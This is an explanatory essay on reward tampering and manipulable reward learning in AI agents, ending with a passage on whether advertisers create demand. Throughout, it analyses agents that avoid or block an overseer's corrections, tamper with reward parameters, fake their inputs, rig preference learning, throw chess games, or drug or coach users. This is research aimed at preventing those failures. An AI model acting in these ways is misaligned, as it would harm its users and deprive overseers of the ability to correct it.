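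The user is supposed to change the parameters when the agent comes by, so not every influence on them is tampering. Everitt and colleagues start from the conditions under which the designer expects the implemented function to come to match the intended one. An agent tampers when it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail. In the grid, the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't step on the parameter squares. This definition includes both feedback tampering and *wireheading*, in which the agent overwrites the function's code directly.

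The definition leaves much to the designer. An assistant that teaches its user to find sources fussy is tampering only if someone listed her existing respect for sources among the conditions, and a designer who never thought of this wouldn't have listed it. The diagram also has no arrow into the intended parameters, so what the user really wants never changes in the model. It can represent a user who gives the wrong correction, but not a user whose own standards have shifted.

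### Scoring the future by the present reward function

A standard agent adds up R(S_t; θ_t) over future steps, where S_t is the state at step t and θ_t is the set of reward parameters in place at that step. Under *current-reward-function optimisation*, an agent choosing its action at step k instead adds up R(S_t; θ_k), scoring every future state it predicts with its current reward function. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code.

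The change removes the arrows from later parameters to the rewards the agent is trying to maximise. The current parameters still affect those rewards, but they are set before the agent acts, so it can't influence them.

Such an agent may undo its own work. It could push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then have to push them out again to make room for diamonds. If it takes this into account when planning, it has a reason to prevent the correction. Its current action can affect its next parameters, which determine its next action, which affects the states it is scoring now. In the grid, an agent that plans this way avoids both the user and the parameter squares and keeps collecting rocks.

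Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, the agent's only remaining incentive concerning the reward function is to preserve it. The function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, carry no information about how the world will develop, and score only states of the world, regardless of what later reward functions are like.

This replaces one incentive to influence the overseer with another. The agent no longer gains by making her easier to please, but it may gain by stopping her from correcting it, for example by persuading her that its present goals are right.

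The other version plans as if it would choose all its future actions using its present reward function, although it will use whatever function it has by then. In the agent's plan, this also removes the arrow from the next parameters to the next action. No path through the later parameters remains, so the agent has no incentive to influence them. The second assumption, about information, is no longer necessary. In the grid, this agent neither avoids the user nor touches the parameter squares, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

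It also has no incentive to seek correction, and might never receive any if the user stood out of its way. A designer who wants an agent to protect its reward function against accidents might prefer the first version, while one who wants to be able to change the function would prefer the second. Designers may make this decision by default when they choose an algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends to ignore future changes to its reward function, whereas some forms of SARSA, a closely related algorithm, take them into account.

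Neither version would have helped with the simulated recommender that learned to make its users more partisan. Its reward function counted clicks and never changed. The recommender changed its users, who are part of the state that the function scores. Current-reward-function optimisation can remove the incentive to change a user's ratings where those ratings only update a reward model, but not where the current function directly rewards the user's future approval.

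### Learning about wants that the agent cannot change

*Direct learning* removes the implemented reward function from the objective. The agent instead tries to maximise the intended reward, which it can't observe, and treats the user's behaviour as evidence about it. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, an agent works with a person towards her goals, which it has to infer from what she does.

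This design removes the direct arrow from the user's feedback to the reward. Feedback can still affect the reward, but only by changing what the agent believes and therefore what it does next. The agent benefits from influencing the feedback only if doing so makes the feedback more informative about the intended reward. In the grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to her as soon as possible, learns that she wants diamonds and collects them. It has a reason to seek correction, unlike an agent that merely doesn't avoid it.

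The result requires versions of the same three assumptions for feedback. Feedback must not directly affect the world, give the agent any information about how the world works, or count as reward in itself. The result also depends heavily on what the agent believes about how feedback arises.

Suppose the agent starts with even odds on whether the user wants rocks or diamonds, and that without coaching she names the right one nine times out of ten. If she says "rocks", the agent should become 90% confident that she wants rocks. Now suppose the agent has coached her to say "rocks" whatever she wants. Her answer then carries no information, so an agent that understands this stays at even odds and gains nothing by coaching her. But an agent whose model leaves out coaching becomes 90% confident anyway. It wouldn't coach her in order to become more confident, since coaching has no effect in its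 model, but it may still coach her by accident and then confidently pursue the wrong goal.

The agent can't learn to correct this mistake from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. So the designer has to specify how feedback depends on what the user wants and on what the agent has done. According to Everitt and colleagues, the usual proposal, which treats the user as roughly rational in pursuing her goal, does not cover feedback the agent has corrupted. A faulty model of this feedback process can also lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

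The remaining incentive, to obtain better information, is mostly welcome, but it doesn't limit how the agent gets that information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about her preferences.

Direct learning also relies on the diagram having no arrow into the intended parameters. If an assistant's praise for quick decisions can change what its user really wants from it, an accurate diagram has a path from the assistant's replies, through her wants, to its reward. The assistant could then gain by giving her wants that are easier to satisfy, even while learning about them honestly. The designer can avoid this by defining the target as what she wanted at the start, but the target would then leave out everything she has learned since.

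### Asking what the user would have wanted

A *counterfactual reward function* is meant to separate the user's feedback from the agent's influence on it. The designer chooses a fixed *safe policy*, intended to have very little effect on the user. The agent works out which reward function would have resulted if it had followed that policy, and uses this function to score what it actually does.

The diagram has two copies of most nodes, one for what really happens and one for what would have happened under the safe policy. The agent's real actions affect the real states and the real feedback. The reward depends on the real states and the hypothetical reward function, which the real actions can't affect, so there is no longer an arrow from the real reward function to the reward. As with direct learning, one informational incentive remains, which is to make the real reward function a better guide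 to the hypothetical one.

In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user updates the parameters can predict that the parameters would come to reward diamonds under this policy. It can then collect diamonds without walking to her first.

The designer no longer has to specify how feedback relates to what the user truly wants. Instead, the agent can learn from experience how people respond, provided their responses follow stable rules that hold in both the real and hypothetical worlds. The three assumptions about the reward function still apply.

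This remedy can interfere with correction because, as Everitt and colleagues note, the agent may ignore a real update that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Many of the most useful corrections are of this kind. Suppose an assistant recommends a heat pump that is too small, and the user tells it to check the size of the house in future. If the assistant had followed a safe policy and recommended nothing, the user would not have seen the mistake or corrected it.

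Armstrong and colleagues call these two kinds of learning process *uninfluenceable*, which they define formally and distinguish from unriggable. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining such a process with the kind of planning that ignores future changes. The agent would then have no incentive to stop the user from changing the learning process. If the process began to go wrong, she could replace it with one that returns the current reward function.

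### A reward function that sees the wrong picture

The remedies so far protect the reward function but not its inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function receive information about only four squares near the agent. The agent can add fake diamonds to this information, as if taping photographs to its camera. If it covers all four squares with fake diamonds and goes to the goal area, it gets the highest possible reward without moving any real diamonds.

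For a human overseer, this corresponds to a deceived judgment. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world. An agent that needs accurate beliefs to plan may know that the photographs are fake. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that ignores future changes to its predictive model has no incentive to corrupt it, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. For the remedy to work, the reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

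### Where the drawing can mislead

Most of these results depend on the diagram having the right arrows. Some arrows are easy to draw, since designers know what they put in the objective. Arrows through a person are harder. For example, colleagues may see a rating and change their behaviour, so that the rating affects the world without passing through the agent. The assumption that the reward function has no direct effect then fails.

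Modellers can also go wrong by treating only part of a system as the agent. Many reinforcement learning systems have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor follows the critic's advice, and training scores the critic on its accuracy. If a diagram treats only the critic as an agent, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's advice to its score, so the modeller would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence either of them. But as Kenton and colleagues point out, the system as a whole is clearly trying to influence both. A diagram that treats the whole system as one agent shows this.

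Their definition of an agent helps determine what the diagram should include. They count as an agent any system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Most trained policies don't meet this definition after training, because nothing updates them, but a policy and its training process together do. The diagram for the assistant that belittles sources out of habit should therefore treat the policy and its training process together as the agent.

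*Proxies* cause problems even when the diagram is correct. Carey and colleagues warn that removing the incentive on one variable has little practical value if an incentive on another leads to the same decisions. Suppose an assistant's objective no longer depends on how much its user cares about sources but still depends on how long she talks to it. If people who care less about sources talk longer, the assistant may learn the same belittling replies as before.

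The proof of the path criterion also covers only a single decision, while an assistant makes thousands. A modeller can treat the whole policy as one decision, but then can't tell which reply an incentive belongs to. The modeller can instead study one reply and hold the others fixed, although in reality they would adapt. *MONA* (2025) applies the criterion step by step to a training method that combines short-sighted optimisation with an overseer's approval. It proves that an ordinary agent can have a control incentive on every later state and reward, whereas an agent trained this way can have one only on the current step's state and rewards. Those rewards include the overseer's approval, so the result does not rule out an incentive to influence her judgment of the current action.

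An overseer's opinions may change even when a correct diagram has no path through them. Everitt and colleagues state that their definition leaves out side effects, including those that every optimal policy would have. Suppose we change one of the invented click figures, so that a moderate user clicks on partisan posts with a chance of 0.55 instead of 0.4. A recommender that scores posts by her original opinions now prefers partisan posts, because 0.55 is more than 0.5. She sees them for a month and becomes partisan, as she would have under the old objective. The recommender gains nothing from this change, and it would have shown her the same posts if her opinions could not change.

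## Riggable and influenceable learning of what people want

An agent that learns what people want by asking them affects what it learns, because it learns only by asking. A causal diagram that shows the agent's reward function as the product of its enquiries will have a path from its questions to that function, whether the agent is enquiring honestly or trying to get a convenient answer. Armstrong and colleagues proposed two tests to tell these apart. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change its expected result. It is *uninfluenceable* if its result depends only on facts about the world. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable ones.

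### From histories to reward functions

Suppose an agent takes n actions and makes an observation after each of them. The complete record of actions and observations is its *history*, h. A *learning process*, ρ, is a rule that takes a complete history and gives a probability for each candidate reward function R:

P(R | h, ρ).

This definition covers far more than people would normally call learning, because it includes any rule from histories to reward functions. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, imagines an agent that has to find out whether humans prefer cake or death. The agent could write on the ground whichever answer suits it and then treat that as the truth, and this would still fit the definition.

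The designer chooses the rule and the agent chooses its policy, π. The agent doesn't know which *environment*, μ, it is in, so it starts with prior probabilities, ξ, for the possible ones and updates them as it observes more. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, scoring each history with the reward function that history leads to. Its actions therefore affect both what it achieves and how it scores the result.

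The example is again the child who asks one parent which career to take up and accepts the answer. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1. There are four possible environments: both parents would say banker, both would say doctor, or they would disagree in one of two ways.

### The two definitions

A learning process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule η, giving the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every history

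P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ).

On the right-hand side, the history appears only in the second factor, which is the agent's confidence that it is in environment μ. The first factor doesn't depend on anything the agent does. So the environment determines which reward function is correct, or at least how likely each one is to be correct, and the agent can only find out which environment it is in. An earlier definition, in *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, also starts from the idea that all uncertainty about the correct reward function comes from uncertainty about the initial state of the world.

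The definition of unriggable uses an average. A reward function gives a number for each history, so one can average several of them, weighting each by its probability:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R.

A process is unriggable if, from every point h_m that the agent might have reached, the expected value of this average,

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × e(h),

is the same for every policy π. Whatever the agent plans to do next, it expects to end up with the same mixture of reward functions.

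An honest investigator shouldn't expect new evidence to shift her beliefs in a particular direction. If a detective expects the next witness to make her more confident that the butler did it, she should already be more confident. *Learning and manipulating learning* calls this conservation of expected evidence and illustrates it with a coin that someone has tossed and covered. Heads selects one reward function and tails another. If the agent looks, it has an even chance of becoming certain of either one, and if it doesn't look, it continues to give them even odds. The expected mixture is the same in both cases, so the agent can choose how much it learns but can't expect looking to favor either reward function. An agent that turns the coin to heads itself violates conservation of expected evidence.

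*Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) translates between this framework and the reward-tampering paper's. In a comment there, Ryan Carey suggested that an uninfluenceable learning process is like a medical treatment that has no effect on any patient, while an unriggable one is like a treatment that has no effect on average. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally would therefore correspond to a process that is unriggable but influenceable.

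"Unriggable" and "uninfluenceable" are easy to confuse. Everitt and colleagues describe "uninfluenceable" as having the same expected output whatever the agent does, which is closer to the meaning of "unriggable".

### Three kinds of parents

Whether the child's enquiry is honest depends on what the child believes about the parents. Armstrong and colleagues work through three cases.

| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says banker | Chance that the father says banker | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father |
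|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on either career | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

If the parents agree, the process is uninfluenceable. The rule η assigns banking to the environment where both would say "banker" and medicine to the environment where both would say "doctor". The child can find out which environment is real by asking either parent.

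If the parents answer independently, the process is unriggable, because the child expects the same even mixture of answers from either parent. But it is influenceable, which we can show by trying to construct η. Suppose the mother says banker. The father's opinion is still unknown, so two environments are equally likely, one in which both parents would say banker and one in which only she would. The child is now certain to become a banker, and η can produce that certainty only if it assigns banking in both environments, including the one in which the father disagrees.

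Suppose the child had asked the father instead and he had said doctor. By the same argument, η must assign medicine in every environment in which he would say doctor, including the one in which the mother would say banker. So η has to assign both banking and medicine to that environment, which is impossible. When the parents disagree, no fact about the world settles which career is right. The child settles it by choosing whom to ask, but doesn't know in advance which career that choice will select.

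If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

The first two rows of the table are identical, so a designer who looked only at average results couldn't tell those families apart.

Small changes in what an agent can do may also make a learning process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that learns from whether a user gives the correct password. As long as the bot can send only one fixed message, the reply is evidence about the user. Once it can send any message, it can tell the user the password and then ask for it.

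### Accepting less by every standard

A riggable process lets an agent choose its reward function, but the agent may have no reason to do so. If both careers gave a reward of 10, the child who knows the parents' answers could still choose between them but would gain nothing by it. When the rewards differ, the agent may accept an outcome that is worse according to every reward function it is considering.

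Suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 2, whichever career the child ends up with. This number is made up for illustration; Armstrong and colleagues use a penalty of 1. The mother still says "banker" and the father still says "doctor".

| | Scored as a banker | Scored as a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 8 | −1 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 2 in both columns, so a child with a settled wish to be either a banker or a doctor would ask him. But this child will become a doctor and get 1 after asking the father, or become a banker and get 8 after asking the mother. The child therefore asks the mother, and would still do so if the penalty for asking her were raised from 2 to anything below 9.

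Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. They prove that an agent following the best policy for an unriggable process never does it. They also prove that any riggable process will lead to this sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions. A relabelling changes which reward function each history leads to but leaves the structure of the learning alone. A designer who has checked a riggable process with one set of rewards therefore can't assume that it will be safe with another.

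For an overseer, the sacrifice is a reason to worry about what an agent might give up to gain influence. An assistant that lowers its user's standards may do worse work by both her old standards and her new ones, because it put some of its effort into persuading her instead of into the work.

### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable process rules out such sacrifices, but it can still let an agent reverse what it learns. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays in a chess game. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours. If it does and the coin lands heads, it plays white but gets its reward if white doesn't win.

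The process is unriggable because, with or without the swap, the agent has a one-half chance of being rewarded for a white win and a one-half chance of the opposite reward. The swap only changes which coin result leads to the reward for a white win, from heads to tails.

Yet the agent should make the swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one. Suppose it would earn an average of 0.5 a game by trying to win. After the swap, it can earn close to 1 by giving its pieces away. The average over both tosses doesn't reflect this gain, because the gain depends on how the reward function matches the side the agent is playing.

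### When unriggable learning is nearly uninfluenceable

Despite the chess example, Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. Take any process that is unriggable given the agent's prior. There is then another process, with its own set of environments and its own prior, such that

- the agent expects the same observations to follow any given history and action;
- every complete history leads to the same average reward function;
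- the new process is uninfluenceable.

Because the averages match, both processes give every policy the same value and so have the same best policies.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) explains the theorem with a ghost that has an opinion about the child's career. The ghost waits to see which parent the child asks, then possesses that parent and gives its own opinion as the answer. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the child hears "banker" half the time from either parent, just as when the parents answer independently. But with the ghost, there is a fact for the child to learn, which is the ghost's opinion.

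The theorem doesn't make the original process any safer, because it preserves the agent's behaviour, good or bad. One can build an uninfluenceable counterpart of the chess example by supposing that a hidden fact determines which colour the agent should want to win. The coin must then land one way if the agent makes the swap and the other way if it doesn't. The swap no longer changes the agent's goal, but it puts the agent on the side that it wants to lose, so the agent still throws the game. *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the equivalence may need "impossible" environments, and a coin like this is a fair example.

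The equivalent process can also involve reward functions that nobody would have asked for. Armstrong and colleagues give an equivalent process for the independent parents that keeps the original four environments. Where both parents would say banker, the correct reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. Where they disagree, it is an even mixture of the two. Once the mother has said banker, the two remaining environments are equally likely, and their reward functions average to the banker's. But in the environment where both parents would say banker, the minus sign means that the child's reward goes up for doing badly as a doctor. The same thing can happen with their algebraic method for making a riggable process unriggable, which adds and subtracts reward functions until the averages match.

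The independent parents and the ghost differ once the child can learn something before asking. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary, and the chance that she will say "banker" rises to 0.8. If the parents answer independently, the father's chance stays at 0.5. Asking her is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, compared with 5.5 for asking him, so the child can push the result towards banking by asking her. If the diary is the ghost's instead, both chances rise to 0.8 and it still makes no difference whom the child asks.

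*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* concludes that an unriggable but influenceable process is unstable, because extra true information will generally make it riggable. Strictly, if the agent could have found the diary, the process was never unriggable, because the definition covers every point the agent might reach. Designers will therefore find it hard to rely on unriggability alone. A capable assistant will learn a great deal about its users before it asks them anything, and its expectations would stay balanced only by coincidence unless some underlying fact kept them balanced.

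### The reward that someone would have written down

The counterfactual method, which uses the reward function that some fixed policy π₀ would have led to, can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In each environment, π₀ leads to certain histories with certain probabilities, and the original learning process turns each history into probabilities for reward functions. Combining these gives the new rule:

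P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h, ρ).

The agent's real policy appears nowhere in it.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If the instruction refers to whatever will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the reward function itself. If it refers to what would have been in the envelope then had nobody turned the agent on, the agent can still write a note, but it can't learn from that note what would otherwise have been there.

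In the career example, suppose π₀ is to ask the mother. Where the parents disagree, the correct career is then whatever she would say, which removes the contradiction. If π₀ had been to ask the father, the same environment would have produced the opposite career. The construction prevents the agent from deciding between the parents, but the designer still does so by choosing π₀.

### Results in a small gridworld

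To compare the agents in practice, Armstrong and colleagues put the career example on a small grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. Money lies directly north and a stethoscope directly south. The banker's reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor's gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and each move costs 0.1 under both. The agent takes on the reward function named by the first parent it visits. If it visits neither, it keeps an even mixture of the two.

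Armstrong and colleagues trained two kinds of agent with Q-learning, 1,000 times for each set-up. The standard agent used this learning process unchanged. The counterfactual agent used the version in which π₀ is the policy of walking straight to the mother, so the right career for this agent is the one she would name. They treated the mother's answer as correct for both agents.

| The parents | What the standard agent does | The reward it expects | Its reward by the mother's word | The counterfactual agent's reward |
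|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Visits neither and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Visits the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, with even odds on either career | Visits the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

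When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the standard agent asks the mother even though it already knows her answer. The learning process counts only answers the agent has heard, so the agent walks over to her and back. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, which earns it 0.4 more reward under either reward function.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids learning. It could predict their answer, but until it asks, half of its reward function still rewards money. This process is riggable only because the agent can decline to ask. If it had to ask a parent, it would become a doctor whichever one it chose. A real assistant could behave similarly without changing its user. If it can predict that she would ask for sources, it may do better by never bringing them up.

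With independent parents, the standard agent visits the father because he is closer. Half the time the mother would have disagreed with him, and the agent then earns −0.3 when scored by her answer, which lowers its average to 2.45.

That last comparison depends on which parent's judgment Armstrong and colleagues chose to count. If they had chosen the father's, the standard agent would have scored 5.2 and the agent that visits the mother only 2.25. The experiment shows what goes wrong when a learning process diverges from its intended target, and that fixing the target prevents the agent from exploiting the difference. It gives no reason to prefer one parent's judgment to the other's.

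### Whether there is anything to find out

To apply these definitions to a real overseer, the designer needs a fact about what the overseer wants that holds before anyone asks her. If the user choosing a heat pump firmly wants sourced figures, she is like the parents who agree, and any sensible question will reveal her preference. But she may have no settled view, as psychologists have found that people often form preferences only when someone asks for them. She might say yes to both "Shall I check the sources?" and "Shall I skip the sources and save you time?" In that case she is like the parents who disagree, and a learning process that accepts her first answer is riggable by any assistant that can predict both answers.

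It is still a fact that she would give different answers to the two questions. The designer can build an uninfluenceable process on this fact by deciding in advance which answer counts, but must base that decision on something other than her answers. *Learning and manipulating learning* argues that facts about the world don't establish preferences without some assumption that connects the two.

A learning process can be unriggable even if it rests on a poor assumption. In the cake-or-death example, the agent meets two guards, one of whom always lies. If it immediately asks one of them at random and accepts the answer, its learning process is unriggable, although half the time it believes the liar. The process becomes riggable if the agent takes the more careful approach of finding the honest guard first and then accepting his answer. Once it suspects that he will say "cake" and that death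 would be easier to supply, it can put off finishing its enquiries or force him to say something else.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah has defended cooperative inverse reinforcement learning on this point. He argues that because the design treats the person's reward function as fixed, an agent with the best policy can't be rigging its learning relative to the prior its designer gave it. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* accepts this where the prior and the updates concern things the agent can't influence. But it warns that many processes only seem to meet this condition. For example, a process that starts with even odds and updates on what the programmer says is entirely riggable.

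It also describes how the same bad behaviour can still occur without rigging. Suppose a person would refuse heroin if asked first but would ask for more after being given some. An agent that assumes she knows her own reward function has to find a function that explains both answers. Under one such function, heroin is good for her whenever the agent gives it to her before asking. The agent may then give her heroin without asking, even though it is updating correctly on the evidence. Shah agreed that this was a serious problem and said he had only meant to rule out rigging. Forbidding all changes in taste would rule out too much, since most people would be happy for an assistant to talk them into trying strawberries. The designer has to build in a judgment about which kinds of persuasion are acceptable.

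The definitions also don't protect people whose reactions are part of the reward. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a reader imagines a process that always returns the same reward function, which measures how much the agent's teacher smiles. The process is unriggable because nothing the agent does can change which reward function it returns, but the agent still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. This is a good objection. An agent whose fixed goal is to collect approval also passes both tests, since it has nothing to learn about its goal.

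A person may make a clear request and later want something different. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. A learning process that always followed her first instruction would be uninfluenceable, but it would also ignore her when she sincerely changed her mind.

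Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore work out a great deal rigorously in advance, but much of the appeal of a correctable agent is that they can fix their mistakes later. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for "almost unriggable" processes that would be easier to specify and modify, but they don't say how much rigging such a process would allow.

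## Do sellers create the demand they find cheapest to meet?

A company depends on its customers' approval much as an approval-seeking agent depends on its ratings. It can make products people already want, or it can try to persuade people to want its existing products. Businesses have had a century of mass advertising in which to try the second approach, so markets offer a test of the idea that an optimiser rewarded for satisfying people will sometimes change what they want instead.

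### Galbraith's dependence effect

People often defend economic growth by saying that more production satisfies more wants. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith attacked this defence in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society* (1958).

1. Producing more goods is important only if people's wants for them are urgent.
2. As a society gets richer, the process of satisfying wants creates more and more of them. This happens passively, when people want what their neighbours have bought, and actively, through advertising and salesmanship.
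3. If production creates a want, satisfying that want can't justify the production.
4. We therefore can't assume that people are better off when production is higher all round.

Galbraith imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. If he had no part in creating the demons, we should applaud the effort to find him shirts. But if he bred them himself, and each new shirt stirs them up further, he might wonder whether to get rid of the demons instead of looking for more shirts.

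Galbraith's argument also applies to overseers. If an assistant has lowered its user's standards, her high ratings no longer show that it is good. But the argument applies to any want that production creates, including wants that are expensive to meet, so it doesn't show that sellers prefer to create the cheap ones.

### Hayek's reply

Friedrich Hayek replied in a 1961 essay, which appears in the Mises Institute's *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He agreed that people learn nearly all their wants from others, apart from food, shelter and sex, but denied that this makes those wants unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before anyone had written one. Schools deliberately teach children to enjoy literature, but that does not make the taste worthless.

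This is a good answer to Galbraith's claim that a contrived want can't be urgent, but a weaker one to his more cautious conclusion that higher production doesn't by itself show higher welfare. To defend teaching children to love Jane Austen, we have to explain what is good about reading her. Their enthusiasm isn't enough, because a school could also teach them to love soap advertisements.

Hayek also objected that Galbraith was vague about whether producers control what people want. Galbraith wrote that wants "depend on" production, which suggests that producers determine them without saying so. Hayek accepted that every producer tries to influence consumers, but argued that each one's success depends on what the others do and on much else. He conceded that if a producer could determine what people want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

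Both men accepted that producers have an influence incentive and act on it, but they disagreed about how much producers achieve. Hayek even considered a consumer under pressure from only one producer, and argued that the example of other people would soon offset any harm. He gave no evidence for this, and his argument works only if there are other people whom the producer hasn't already persuaded.

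### What an advertisement changes

In *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, Bagwell (2003) describes the three main explanations economists have given for why people respond to advertising. The *persuasive* view, which dominated the first half of the twentieth century, is that advertising changes people's tastes. They become attached to a brand that may be no better than its rivals and keep buying it when its price rises. The *informative* view, which Chicago economists championed from the 1960s, is that people don't know what is for sale or at what price, and advertisements are an easy way to find out. The *complementary* view is that people's tastes stay fixed, but they get more from a product because it is advertised. For example, someone who wants prestige may get more of it from a watch that everyone has seen advertised. Bagwell concludes that no one view fits every market.

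Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, set out to explain advertising without any change in tastes. In their model, a household wants things such as health or prestige, which it produces from the goods it buys. If it buys x units of a good and believes that each one yields g units of what it really wants, it gets

Z = g × x.

When the good costs p, each unit of Z costs p/g. Advertising raises g. Suppose a one-dollar bottle of mouthwash seems to provide one evening of confidence in company before a campaign and two after it. The price of a confident evening then falls from a dollar to 50 cents. The household will want more such evenings, even though its taste for confidence hasn't changed, and if it wants more than twice as many, it will buy more mouthwash.

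The household's belief doesn't have to be true, since Stigler and Becker allow for knowledge "whether real or fancied". They also point out that an advertisement's content doesn't determine whether it is informative or persuasive. For example, an offer to sell a genuine dollar bill for ten cents is accurate and would persuade almost anyone.

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, developed the complementary view. Marginal Revolution's *Did Gary Becker prove that advertising is informative?* (2006) illustrates it with Nike shoes, which make their owner cool only if advertising has given the shoes a cool image among the owner's peers. But the economist John Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, points out that advertising can also sell shoes by making people unhappy with the ones they have. Under Becker and Murphy's theory, people will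 pay for an advertisement that adds to their enjoyment, but an advertiser has to pay or force them to watch one that doesn't. Quiggin concludes that most advertising is unwelcome.

These accounts differ on what would count as overseer-shaping. On the persuasive view, an advertisement that makes people content with a cheaper product has shifted their standard. On the informative view, an honest advertisement is like an assistant pointing out a table of sources that its user had missed. In Stigler and Becker's model, standards do not shift, but a false belief about a product would be a deceived judgment. On the complementary view, an advertisement that makes a woman's old shoes feel shabby has not changed her tastes and may not have changed her beliefs, so it would not count as overseer-shaping.

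That last result is a reason for caution about assuming fixed tastes. A user who has stopped caring about sources now approves of answers she would once have sent back. If her tastes are fixed, we could say that she always wanted reassurance and now gets more of it from a confident tone. Stigler and Becker defend their assumption as the more useful one for explaining behaviour, and it may be, but what she approves of has changed on either description.

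### When changing demand pays better than improving the product

The break-even example assumed that an agent keeps the whole benefit of an easier standard. A seller may have to share it, because rivals can also supply the new demand. Suppose that a campaign costs a and creates demand for n extra units. The seller captures a share k of this demand and earns a margin m on each unit, which is the price minus the cost of supply. The campaign is profitable if

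k × n × m > a.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mouthwash maker spends $1 million on making people worry about their breath. Those people then buy 5 million more bottles, each with a margin of 40 cents, for a total margin of $2 million. The company needs at least half of those sales to recover what it spent. If rivals take 60% of them, it loses $200,000.

The cost of supply matters just as much. If each bottle cost 20 cents more to make and sold for the same price, the company would have to capture all of the new demand for the campaign to break even. So, other things being equal, a seller gains most by creating wants it can meet cheaply.

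The company could spend the $1 million on a better flavour instead. If the new flavour sold 3 million more bottles at the same margin, the company would make a profit of $200,000. The campaign would then be the better choice only if the company captured more than 60% of the demand the campaign created. But rivals can copy flavours too, and the more of the benefit they take, the lower this threshold becomes.

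A seller can keep more of the benefit of advertising by promoting its own brand instead of the whole product category. But this may only move customers from one company to another. Bagwell explains that the economist Alfred Marshall called this "combative" advertising, as opposed to "constructive" advertising, which gives people useful information.

Stigler and Becker describe a case where competition increases a seller's incentive to influence customers. A jeweller competes with sellers of furs, large cars and fashionable clothes, because all of these provide prestige. Advertising makes each piece of jewellery seem to provide more prestige. If the jeweller were the only source of prestige, this extra supply would lower the price that people would pay for each unit of it. A jeweller with many competitors is too small to affect that price, so it gains more from advertising. This assumes that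 the jeweller can make its products stand out just as easily when it has many competitors, and Stigler and Becker acknowledge that the result might otherwise fail.

### The effects of television advertising

*From Galbraith to Economic Freedom*, published by the IEA, a British free-market institute, claims that no scientific study has validated Galbraith's analysis. The institute isn't neutral, but the best large study of advertising also suggests that most companies have little control over what people buy.

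In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman studied 288 established American brands of packaged consumer goods. They matched weekly sales in 12,671 stores from 2010 to 2014 with the television advertising in each local market. Companies tend to advertise where and when they already expect high sales, which makes advertising look more effective than it is, so the researchers adjusted for each store's usual sales, the time of year, national sales in each month, prices and rivals' advertising. They argue that the remaining differences in advertising are close to random, because companies buy up to 80% of it well in advance and can't target it precisely. They got nearly the same results when they compared counties on either side of the borders between television markets.

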